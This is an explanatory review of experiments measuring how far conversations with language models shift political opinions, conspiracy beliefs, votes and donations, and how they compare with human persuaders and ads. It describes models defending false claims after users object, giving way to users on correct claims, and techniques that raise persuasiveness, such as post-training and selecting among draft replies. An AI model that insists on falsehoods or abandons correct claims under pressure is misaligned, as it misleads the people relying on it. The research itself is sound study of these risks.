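# How persuasive language models are, and what it costs when they argue confidently for something false

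## The question, and how persuasion is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can argue for a position. Since 2023, researchers have had people discuss a political issue, a conspiracy theory or a quiz question with a model, and have measured how much the conversation changed their views. It often changed them considerably, and in several experiments it changed them more than a human persuader did. But models also make false claims, and they sometimes keep defending a false claim after a user objects. How a model should handle a disagreement therefore depends partly on how persuasive it is.

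Suppose a woman who does her own taxes correctly tells a chatbot that the filing deadline has moved from 31 October to 30 September. The model's training text predates the change, so it gives the old date. When she objects, it gives six fluent reasons why October must be correct, including that the date is in the statute, that amendments of that kind take effect a year later, and that the September date belongs to a different form. If she believes them, she files a month late and pays a penalty.

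Suppose instead that the deadline is still 31 October, but she has misread a notice and thinks it has moved to the end of November. The model gives the right date, she objects, and the model apologises and agrees with her. She files a month late and pays the same penalty.

When a user disputes a claim, a model can make two errors. The first is to insist when it is wrong, by continuing to assert and defend the claim. The second is to give way when it is right, by dropping or softening the claim just because the user objected, without any new evidence. A model that insists less will make the first error less often and the second more often. Which error does more harm overall depends on how often the model is wrong in such disputes, how much its arguments change people's views, how long the change lasts, and what people do as a result.

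The more persuasive a model is, the more harm it can do by insisting on October in the first case, and the more good it can do by insisting on it in the second. Evidence that models persuade people therefore doesn't settle whether they should insist, unless we also know how often they are right. Most of the experiments measure how much people change their views, and their results are easy to misread without some idea of how they were obtained.

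### How a persuasion experiment works

The largest set of experiments so far is a good example of the standard design. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants passed a short writing test, gave demographic details, and were randomly assigned one political issue. They rated their agreement with statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box. Those randomly assigned to the treatment group then chatted with a model instructed to win them over to a particular position. The chats had to last between two and ten turns, and averaged seven turns and about nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again on the same scale.

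The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average final rating minus that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Researchers usually give it in percentage points (pp). If the treatment group averages 62 and the control group 52, the effect is 10 pp.

Random assignment allows researchers to call a difference between groups an effect of the conversation. People who choose to argue with chatbots about immigration probably differ from people who don't, and that alone might explain a gap between the two. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference has to come from the conversation or from luck, and a large sample keeps differences due to luck small.

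Studies of persuasion need a control group because people's ratings can change even when nothing has persuaded them. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, kept only participants who rated their chosen conspiracy theory at 50 or above. Some of them will have given an unusually high rating that day and will give a lower one the next time whatever happens in between, an effect called regression to the mean. To measure it, the researchers had a control group talk with the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats versus dogs. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 1.4 points in that group and by 14.6 points among people who discussed their theory, so discussing the theory accounts for about 13 points of the drop.

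The first rating lets researchers adjust for where each person began, which makes the estimate more precise. But someone who has just written down "80" may feel bound to stay near it, or may guess what the study is about. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) tested *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* and found that asking twice improved precision without biasing the estimated effect. To check for two related problems, Costello and colleagues moved the first rating to before participants had set out their evidence and, in another condition, removed that evidence from the statement participants rated. Neither change detectably altered the result.

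People who leave halfway can bias the result in a less obvious way. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, 5.1 percent of those in the full conversation dropped out before the final rating, against 2.4 percent in the control group. If the model had annoyed the people who quit, those who remained would make the group look more persuadable than it was. The usual remedy is to include the dropouts and assume that their views did not change. The effect was still 12.5 points under that assumption.

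### What an average can hide

In a hypothetical example, three groups of ten people rate a claim on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and everyone starts at 80.

| Group | What happens | Average fall | People who end below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All ten fall by 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | Two fall by 50, eight stay put | 10 | 2 |
| C | Six fall by 20, two stay put, two rise by 10 | 10 | 0 |

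Reporting only the average would give the same figure for all three. Yet a taxpayer whose confidence in the September deadline drops from 80 to 70 will presumably still file in September, while one whose confidence drops to 30 will not. When the harm comes from an action, it depends on how many people change their minds enough to act differently, and the average can shift by 10 points without anyone doing so.

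Some studies publish enough detail to show more than the average change in belief. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, 23 percent of participants who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it after discussing their theory, compared with 1.5 percent of the control group. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) compared people's beliefs before and after they read a model's answer and found no change of any kind in 22.1 percent of cases.

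Two ratings also don't show when a person's view changed, such as whether the taxpayer wavered at the first reason or only at the sixth. To find out, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built a platform called PersuasionTrace, described in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. Participants give the usual 0–100 rating before and after the dialogue, and after every message from the model. The persuader in their human experiments was OpenAI's GPT-5. It argued for a proposition if the participant's first rating was 50 or lower and against it otherwise.

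The 84 people fell into two groups of about equal size. One group of 44 barely moved, by an average of 0.04 of the scale, while the other 40 moved by an average of 0.44. The overall average of about 0.23 describes neither group well. Those who moved did so early, then drifted partway back and settled.

This evidence is only suggestive, and Moore and colleagues call their findings provisional. Their clustering procedure sorts people into groups whether or not there is a real gap between them, and they note that the split mostly reflects how far people moved overall. Asking people for a number after every message may also affect how far they move, for instance by encouraging them to hold steady. Still, if the early movement also appears in larger samples, most of the damage in the deadline case would come from the first reason or two, before the user had had much chance to reply.

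### Opinions and facts

Most of the political experiments measure attitudes. Moore and colleagues' propositions included the claim that social media are making people stupid, and Hackenburg and colleagues used stances on British policy. A conversation may move someone 10 points towards such a stance, but we have no answer key for judging whether the person is now better or worse off. The model may have supplied good arguments that were new to the person. It may also have supplied false statistics, a problem the attitude scale doesn't detect, so researchers have to check the claims separately.

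Factual questions have a right answer, even if nobody in the conversation knows it. If the correct filing date is in September and a conversation changes someone's belief from September to October, that change is itself harmful.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment built around this difference. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted during the quiz with a persuader, either another participant or a model. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Comparing their scores with those of people who worked alone gives a direct measure of how much accuracy and money participants gained or lost through persuasion.

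Studies like this one often report a compliance rate, the share of answers that match what the persuader argued for. This rate can overstate the persuader's effect because it includes people who would have given that answer anyway. Suppose 30 out of 100 people choose the wrong answer when they work alone, and 50 out of 100 choose it after a persuader argues for it. The compliance rate is 50 percent, but the persuader increased the number of wrong answers by only 20.

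Conspiracy beliefs are more like factual beliefs than attitudes. Participants rate how likely a statement is to be true, and the evidence against many popular theories is clear, so a fall in belief counts as an improvement. This holds only when the theory is false, and Costello and colleagues point out that some conspiracies are real.

### Told to defend a falsehood, or simply mistaken

When a model in the quiz argued for a wrong answer, it was following the experimenters' instructions. We call this an instructed falsehood. The model in the deadline case made an honest mistake, since its task was to give the user the right date and it gave a wrong one. In both cases the user sees confident text supporting something false, so it is easy to mistake a result about one for a measurement of the other.

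Falsehoods that a model is told to argue for may be more or less persuasive than those it states by mistake. They may be more persuasive because a model instructed to persuade has no other task, whereas an assistant that is merely mistaken may mention an exception or suggest that the user check. But a model that has to defend a wrong quiz answer is often contradicting most of its training text. A model that gives an outdated filing date can draw on real statutes and guidance pages that were correct until last year, so mistakes of that sort may be the most believable.

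The quiz also differed from everyday chatbot use because Liu and colleagues warned their quiz takers that a partner's input "may or may not be helpful", and about half of the persuasion attempts pointed to the wrong answer. Someone who uses a chatbot for taxes has probably already had many correct answers from it, and so has less reason to be suspicious.

An experiment on instructed falsehoods cannot measure how often a model makes honest mistakes, or how often it defends them, because the experimenters fixed both. The political experiments fall between instructed falsehoods and honest mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade, and in most conditions did not ask for anything false, but some of the models' claims were still inaccurate.

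### Paid participants, and the wish to please

A frequent objection to this research is that participants may simply give the answer they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who rates a belief at 80, argues with a chatbot for ten minutes, and then sees the same question again can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find. A model could therefore look persuasive when nobody has changed their mind.

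Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for demand effects by rerunning five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 online participants. They told a random share of participants what each study was about, in some versions by stating the hypothesis. On average, this made no difference to the results. Even offering some participants money to answer as the researchers expected shifted the results in only some of the experiments, and not in the pooled data. Mummolo and Peterson do not claim to have ruled out demand effects. Part of their explanation for the null result is that participants in an ordinary survey experiment see only one version of the material and have to guess what the others look like. This explanation fits AI persuasion poorly, because the aim of a debate with a chatbot is obvious to the participant.

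*Just the Facts* tests more directly whether people shift their ratings out of politeness. Costello and colleagues told one group beforehand that the model would try to change their minds, which should have made the shift larger if people were being polite. Belief fell by 9.1 points in this group, against 10.9 in the standard version. The range of uncertainty around the difference runs from about 6 points less persuasion to about 2.5 points more, so a large boost from politeness looks unlikely. The test is not conclusive, because participants in the standard version may have guessed the aim anyway, and the announcement may have put some people on their guard, masking the politeness of others.

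To estimate how much participants' guesses about what researchers want can distort results, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately signalled the expected result to participants in 11 classic tasks. The resulting bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. Initial ratings in the standard version of the first *Just the Facts* experiment had a standard deviation of 15.6 points, so a distortion of that size would be about 2 points. The conversion is rough, and the tasks were quite unlike a conversation about the moon landings, but most of the effect would remain after subtracting 2 points. In a more recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) also conclude that the likely impact is limited and that good design normally prevents it from being a problem.

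It also helps to measure outcomes where agreeing just to be polite costs participants money. A quiz taker paid for correct answers, for example, loses money by picking a wrong one to be agreeable. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured real donations from participants' own bonus payments. They also argue that politeness alone would not easily explain effects still detectable months later.

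So most of the movement in these experiments is probably real, but it is much less clear whether it would occur outside them. The participants in that 2026 study had volunteered, were talking to strangers, and were paid for conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. People who would never volunteer may respond differently, and few people spend that long in an argument about policy without being paid. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it guarantees a fair comparison only among the people who took part.

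The tax case differs from the experiments in ways that could make the woman either easier or harder to persuade. She started the conversation because she needed an answer, so she doesn't have to be paid to read the reply. She also risks a penalty, which gives her a reason to check it. Liu and colleagues barred their quiz participants from searching the web, on pain of exclusion. Their accuracy figures therefore measure a persuader's effect on people who can rely only on the conversation, whereas she could consult the tax office's website.

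## How far a conversation moves political opinions and conspiracy beliefs

In three British studies, talking to a chatbot about a policy moved people's agreement with a statement about it by an average of 9.4 percentage points, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with the statement beforehand. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the studies between December 2024 and May 2025 and published them in *Science* in December 2025. They began with ten policy stances from opinion polls, on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and taxation, and chose stances with moderate public support so that ratings had room to rise or fall. They later added almost 700 more, balanced between left-wing and right-wing positions, so the result doesn't depend on one topic where the models happened to have good arguments.

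A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 pp, GPT-4.5 by 10.5, xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1, and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 8.6. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with about 1.6 pp more persuasion. But the two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, and the newer one was 3.5 pp more persuasive in a direct comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to post-training, the stage in which developers shape how an already capable model responds. They also raised the effect of a small, freely available model, Llama 3.1-8B, from about 6 pp to about 9 by having a second model pick the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. With every setting at its most persuasive, they estimate an effect of 15.9 pp overall and 26.5 pp among people who initially disagreed. A developer can therefore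 make a chatbot considerably more persuasive through an update, perhaps without intending to.

A written argument alone can produce much of the effect. Some participants read a 200-word argument by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of chatting with the model. Chatting was more persuasive by 2.9 pp for GPT-4o and 3.6 pp for GPT-4.5, which is 41 and 52 percent more. The written argument therefore moved people by about 7 pp, roughly two-thirds as much as the conversation did. If disputes about facts work the same way, a single long reply defending the October deadline could do most of the damage that a full conversation would. The remaining third may come from extra arguments rather than the back-and-forth, because a nine-minute chat has room for many more of them than a 200-word text.

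### Candidates and a ballot measure

Changing people's minds about candidates is a harder test of persuasion than changing their minds about policies, because people who have taken a side in a national election have usually heard plenty about both candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments during three election campaigns for *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In the United States, they recruited 2,306 people before the 2024 presidential election. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump) and explained it in writing. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. The chat took about six minutes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, and the chatbot had instructions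 to be positive, respectful and fact-based.

These experiments measure the gap between people who talked to one candidate's chatbot and people who talked to the other's. In the United States, the gap was 2.9 points. The two chatbots argued for opposite sides, so if they were equally effective, each moved people by only about 1.4 points. The British figure of 9.4 percentage points is the effect of arguing for one side alone, compared with no persuasive conversation, so the difference between the two results is even larger than it looks.

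Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. The table gives the gaps for both questions. The Canadian and Polish figures come from the standard version of the chatbot, which only some participants in those countries used.

| Election | Participants | Gap in candidate preference (points) | Gap in stated votes (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
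| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The chatbots had most of their effect on people who initially opposed their candidate. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and that opponents in Canada and Poland moved by about 10 points. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters less, by 1.5 points according to Waldron and by more than two according to Smithsonian magazine. These are before-and-after changes, so regression to the mean may account for a little of the movement.

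The largest shifts came in Massachusetts, where 501 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Here Lin and colleagues did have a control group for people with strong views. Strong opponents of the measure who talked to a chatbot arguing for it ended 14.8 points more favourable than strong opponents in the control group. There were only 99 of them, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Strong supporters became 5.6 points less favourable after talking to a chatbot arguing against it. Among people without strong views, those who heard the case for legalisation ended 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case against.

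In the peer review file that Nature published for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers suggest that conversations about the presidential race moved people so little because Americans had already heard so much about Trump that a few more facts made little difference. The Massachusetts result fits this explanation, because it came from American voters in the same campaign season. So does an exploratory analysis in which people more involved in politics moved less. But the experiments differed in other ways, and one referee thought the research design might account for much of the contrast between countries.

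If prior exposure is what matters, the taxpayer is probably more like the Massachusetts voters than the presidential voters, because few people have heard arguments about whether a filing deadline changed, let alone six at once.

### Compared with advertising

Campaigns already spend heavily on persuasion, so advertising is a natural comparison. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on vote choices as less than one percentage point. David Rand, a senior author of both the British and the election studies, told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*) that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than expected from campaign ads. Waldron puts the pro-Harris chatbot's effect on Trump voters at about four times that of ads tested in the 2016 and 2020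 elections.

The fourfold ratio overstates the chatbots' advantage because it is based on the American group that moved most. Across all participants, splitting the gap between the two chatbots evenly gives each an effect of about 1.4 points, which is much closer to the effect of an ad. In text they proposed in reply to the referees, the researchers wrote that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional ads, particularly in the presidential race. The comparison is also indirect, because the ads were tested years earlier on different people with different questions, and any of those differences could change the ratio.

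In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, with 10,417 participants in total, that each assigned some people to a chatbot and others to an ad. The first was about whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. One group chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. The chat and the video each raised the share of people in favour by about 13 percentage points, and the researchers could not distinguish the two effects.

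A three-minute video is longer than most political ads, so the second experiment used real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. It also used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and added transgender rights and the minimum wage as topics. The chatbot still did no better than the ads, which were slightly more persuasive on the five-point agreement scale.

The result changed when three members of the team repeated the comparison in August 2025 with 12,988 people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that chatbots raised support on the immigration question by 20.3 pp, against 13.5 pp for a short video ad. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect (22.4 pp) and Grok 4 the smallest (18.8 pp), with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 in between. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 pp, against an estimated 5.9 pp for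 the ad. A technical fault had replaced that ad with a blank page, so the researchers took its effect from the earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples.

These figures look larger than the 9.4 pp from Britain partly because they measure something different, the change in the share of participants who support a position. That share rises when someone moves from neutral to mildly in favour, but not when someone moves from strongly to mildly opposed. On an issue where many people are near the middle, small shifts in opinion can change the share a lot.

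Chen and colleagues credit the newer models with the improvement, and they may be right, but the chatbot's instructions and the amount it wrote also changed. In the earlier study, the researchers told the chatbot to write at an eighth-grade reading level, build rapport and acknowledge people's emotions, and it typically wrote about 260 to 280 words per conversation. In the later one, they told it simply to persuade, or to persuade with information, and it wrote 614. If longer replies contain more arguments, the older model might also have beaten the ads had it written more. A follow-up in November 2025 tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on 6,157 people, with the chatbot always arguing against the participant's existing view. It had no video group, so its results can't show whether the models or the instructions caused the improvement.

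An ad also takes much less time and effort from its audience than a conversation does. It lasts half a minute, and it reaches people who would never have chosen to watch it. Even if a chatbot were 50% more persuasive per person, it could reach so few people that a campaign would do better to buy the ad.

### Conspiracy beliefs

People often hold conspiracy theories for years and have practice defending them, so these beliefs might seem harder to shift than views on college fees. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this with 2,190 Americans in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024), which preceded their *Just the Facts*.

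Each participant described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into a short statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The participant then had a three-round conversation with the model, which was instructed to answer that particular evidence and reduce their belief, and rated the statement again. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated.

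Suppose someone believes that NASA staged the moon landings because the flag seems to wave in the film, although the moon has no wind. The model might start with the flag rather than a general defence of the space programme. It might explain that a horizontal rod held the flag out, and that a flag keeps swinging for longer after an astronaut twists it into the ground because there is no air to slow it down. If the person then brings up the missing stars in the photographs, the model can explain that too. Someone writing an article to debunk the theory has to guess which evidence readers find convincing, and a reader can dismiss the article for ignoring the point that matters to them.

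Belief fell by an average of about 20 percent of its starting level, which would be a drop of 16 points for someone who began at 80. The effect appeared for old theories, such as those about John F. Kennedy's assassination, and for recent ones about Covid-19 and the 2020 presidential election. It also appeared among people who said the theory was important to their identity. The fall in *Just the Facts* was similar, at about 13 points.

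In *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* (2025), Boissin and colleagues tested whether people are persuaded because they defer to a computer as neutral or all-knowing. If so, the effect should shrink when they believe that a human is writing. Waldron reports that the model's arguments still reduced belief when people thought they were talking to a human expert, which suggests that the arguments themselves were persuasive.

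The same held for immigration policy. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues had the chatbot introduce itself to some people as an AI and to others as another participant. The chatbot's overall effect was 0.36 on the five-point scale, and the difference between the two versions was 0.00 (standard error 0.03). If people respond to the arguments and largely ignore their source, telling users that an answer comes from an AI will not protect them much when the answer is wrong.

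Lin and colleagues note that the effects on conspiracy beliefs are about as large as the effects they found in Canada, Poland and Massachusetts, and far larger than those in the American presidential race. Prior exposure could explain this as well. Someone who has followed a conspiracy theory for years has heard a lot in its favour, but may never have heard a detailed answer to the piece of evidence they find most convincing. In these studies the model was usually right, so the results show how much good a model can do by arguing for something true. A true claim may be easier to argue for than a false one, so we cannot assume that a mistaken model would have as large an effect.

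### Whether the effects hold outside a study

One of the Nature referees doubted that the effects on voters would hold in a real campaign, where people may be distracted, cynical and reluctant to talk to a chatbot. In reply, Lin and colleagues conceded that getting voters to talk to one would be "a major challenge", especially the opponents whose views shifted most. They also acknowledged that people who sign up for survey panels and choose to take part in AI studies may respond more strongly than others. Vargiu and Nai, who were among the referees, add that voters in a real campaign hear many competing messages and can ignore any source they like.

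Chen and colleagues tested how many people would start such a conversation. They spent about $200 on Meta ads inviting people to chat with their chatbot about politics, and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. They then ran an ad offering a dollar to anyone who took part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages. The researchers also compared transcripts and found that people who came through Meta were less willing to engage than the paid survey participants.

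From these numbers, they estimated that a chatbot costs a campaign $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for video ads. The comparison depends heavily on how much of the effect measured in a survey they assumed would remain in a real campaign. They had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an ad's survey effect would remain when the same ad ran on YouTube. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. They used the lowest figure for the ads, but assumed that the chatbot would keep its entire effect. With the median figure, the ads would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot, so the case for chatbots as a campaign tool is weaker than it appears from the published estimates.

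That argument is weaker for the chatbots people already use. A campaign has to pay to reach its audience, but the woman with the tax question started the conversation on her own. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that 121 million people used the main chatbots every day in March 2025. A model that gets a deadline wrong may mislead its users without anyone paying to reach them.

It is harder to say whether the argument would move her as much as it moves a survey participant. In the British studies, participants could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so they did more than the fee required. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would sustain such demanding discussions outside a survey. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants in the election studies knew the chatbot would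 try to persuade them. This may have made them more guarded than someone who has simply asked for help. In Canada, people who trusted AI more were also easier to persuade. If volunteers for AI studies trust AI more than the public does, the experiments overstate the effect on the public, though perhaps not on regular chatbot users, who presumably trust AI at least as much as the volunteers do.

Nobody has measured the discount for conversations like hers. Applying the experts' 14 percent to the British average would reduce 9.4 pp to about 1.3 pp, but the experts were judging ads that interrupt people who want to watch something else. Someone waiting for an answer to their own question is likely to read it more carefully, so the effect should probably be discounted less.

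## Models against human persuaders, with and without personal information

People also change each other's minds, so the effects in the previous section might come more from conversation in general than from anything specific to models. Researchers have tested this by giving people and models the same persuasion task. In the first comparisons, models were about as persuasive as people. In the largest recent one, they were more persuasive than every group of people the researchers recruited, including world champion debaters.

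*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the earliest comparisons, run in November and December 2022. Participants rated their support for a smoking ban or an assault weapons ban from 0 to 100 before and after reading a short message in favour of it, written by a model (GPT-3 or GPT-3.5) or by an ordinary person. Compared with a control group, the models' messages raised support for the smoking ban by 3.6 points and the human ones by 3.4. For the weapons ban, the figures were 1.8 and 2.4. Neither difference between the models' and humans' effects was distinguishable from zero, and the intervals rule out a gap of much more than two points in either direction.

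In the weapons experiment, 94 percent of people who read a model's message thought a human had written it. They still responded to a difference in style, rating the writers of the models' messages as better informed, more logical, less angry and less inclined to tell stories than the human writers.

Other early comparisons had similar results. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews several from 2023, in which GPT-3 was roughly as persuasive as crowd workers and almost as persuasive as professional propagandists. In one, people preferred GPT-3's messages about vaccination to ones written by humans, though people can prefer a message without changing their minds.

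*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. The estimate favoured models by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, this difference is half a point.

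This average mostly describes older models and formats that limited what they could do. Hölbling and colleagues ended their search in May 2025. Five of their 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and in seven the model wrote a single fixed message. Nearly half of the participants came from Chen and colleagues' experiments, which compared models with a video or a campaign ad rather than a person in a conversation. So the meta-analysis is good evidence that early models had no general advantage, but weak evidence about how a current model would do against a person in a chat.

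The results also varied widely between studies, and the meta-analysis can't really explain why. The model, the format and the topic made no detectable difference when analysed separately. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed all three together, each seemed to matter, but GPT-3 also appeared more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. All the GPT-3 estimates came from single messages and all the Claude estimates from conversations. With 12 data points, the analysis can hardly separate the effect of the model from that of the format, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may fit noise.

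### Debaters, canvassers and a tournament

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give human persuaders the best possible chance in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments from October 2025 to May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The first three used much the same design as the earlier British studies, with ten policy stances. A website randomly matched participants with a model or with a human persuader who was online at the same time. Participants chatted by text without knowing whether their partner was a human or a model. The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade by providing information.

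The human persuaders ranged from people with no special skill to people who argue for a living. The 132 ordinary participants earned £12 an hour, and the top tenth got £10 extra. To find naturally persuasive people, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 others and invited roughly the best tenth back. These 87 could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how persuasive they were relative to the AI.

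The 56 elite debaters competed for the same rewards. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues by vote and did about eight hours of paid research. The 19 professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers and earned £140 an hour.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect, pp (95% interval) | Models' lead over them, pp (95% interval) |
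|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The models' own effect was about 13 percentage points across the three experiments and about 14 in the first two. The two figures in the last row add up to almost 14, rather than almost 13 as in the other rows, because that row uses only the second experiment.

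Elite debaters moved people 3.6 points further than ordinary participants did, and the models beat the debaters by more than that.

A group average could still hide a few people who matched the models. The researchers estimated how persuasive each of 318 people was, and the highest estimate was 9.9 pp, four points below the models. The method slightly underrates the best persuaders because it pulls each estimate towards the group's average to reduce the effect of luck. That effect is large, since each person had only about eight to 25 conversations, depending on the group. Even without the adjustment, only three of the 318 scored significantly above the models. If the persuaders had been as good as the models, about 16 would have scored that high by chance.

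The models were especially persuasive with participants who initially opposed the stance. Of these participants, 48 percent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group. This is relevant to the tax case, where the harm occurs only if the woman changes her position.

Human persuaders were no more persuasive when they relied on warmth, supposedly their strength, than when they relied on facts. In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. The models were 6.0 pp more persuasive than the humans in these conversations. This isn't a clean test, because the persuaders chose their own approach, and some may have turned to stories because the facts weren't working.

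### Slowing the model down

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap by improving the humans and restricting the model. First, 43 of the elite debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19 percent more words per message, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may have helped them a little or not at all.

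Limiting the model's speed and reply length worked much better. In the first experiment, the human debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The researchers therefore created a constrained version that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for about 51 words.

Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the limit every day to bring the overall average to the right length. Let *E* be the average they wanted, *M* the model's average so far, and *p* the share of the planned conversations already collected. The next day's limit was

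(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

If the target is 51 words and the model has averaged 70 over the first quarter of the conversations, the next limit is (51 − 0.25 × 70) / 0.75, or about 45 words. This lower limit is meant to make later replies short enough to offset the long early ones.

With these limits, the models' lead disappeared. The difference between the constrained models and the coached debaters was 0.0 percentage points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, and the constrained models were 4.2 points less persuasive than the same models writing freely. Participants stayed for 6.4 turns with the constrained models and 6.5 with the unconstrained ones, so the drop was not due to people leaving early. The unconstrained models' lead came from writing five times as much in a fraction of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues think this matters because longer replies contain more factual claims.

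This result also helps to explain the early ties. The models and people in Bai and colleagues' experiments each wrote a single message of under 200 words, so the models had no advantage from being able to write quickly and at length. Newer models may also be more persuasive for other reasons, but the ties don't show that GPT-3 wrote much worse than newer models do.

The researchers limited length and speed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A wait of a minute and a half might make a message of any length less persuasive by giving people time to think of objections. A developer who wanted a chatbot to be less persuasive when it might be wrong could easily shorten its replies, but this experiment doesn't show that shorter replies alone would be enough.

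Typing also slowed the humans down. A debater who writes 54 words in 95 seconds could say well over 200 in that time, so people may do much better against models in speech than in text. The website slowed them further by blocking copy and paste and by not letting them type until the other person had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues did this to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and they acknowledge that it may have made the humans somewhat less persuasive. The results therefore apply to typed conversations, which is how many people use chatbots.

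### Asking for money

The fourth experiment tested whether the models' advantage in changing opinions extended to raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to a model about an unrelated topic. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

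Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 percentage points more of their bonus (about 7p), and people who talked to the model gave 21.3 points more (about 21p). The gap of 14.7 points (interval 11.3 to 18.1) is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model persuaded more people to give something than the canvassers did, and those who gave also gave more.

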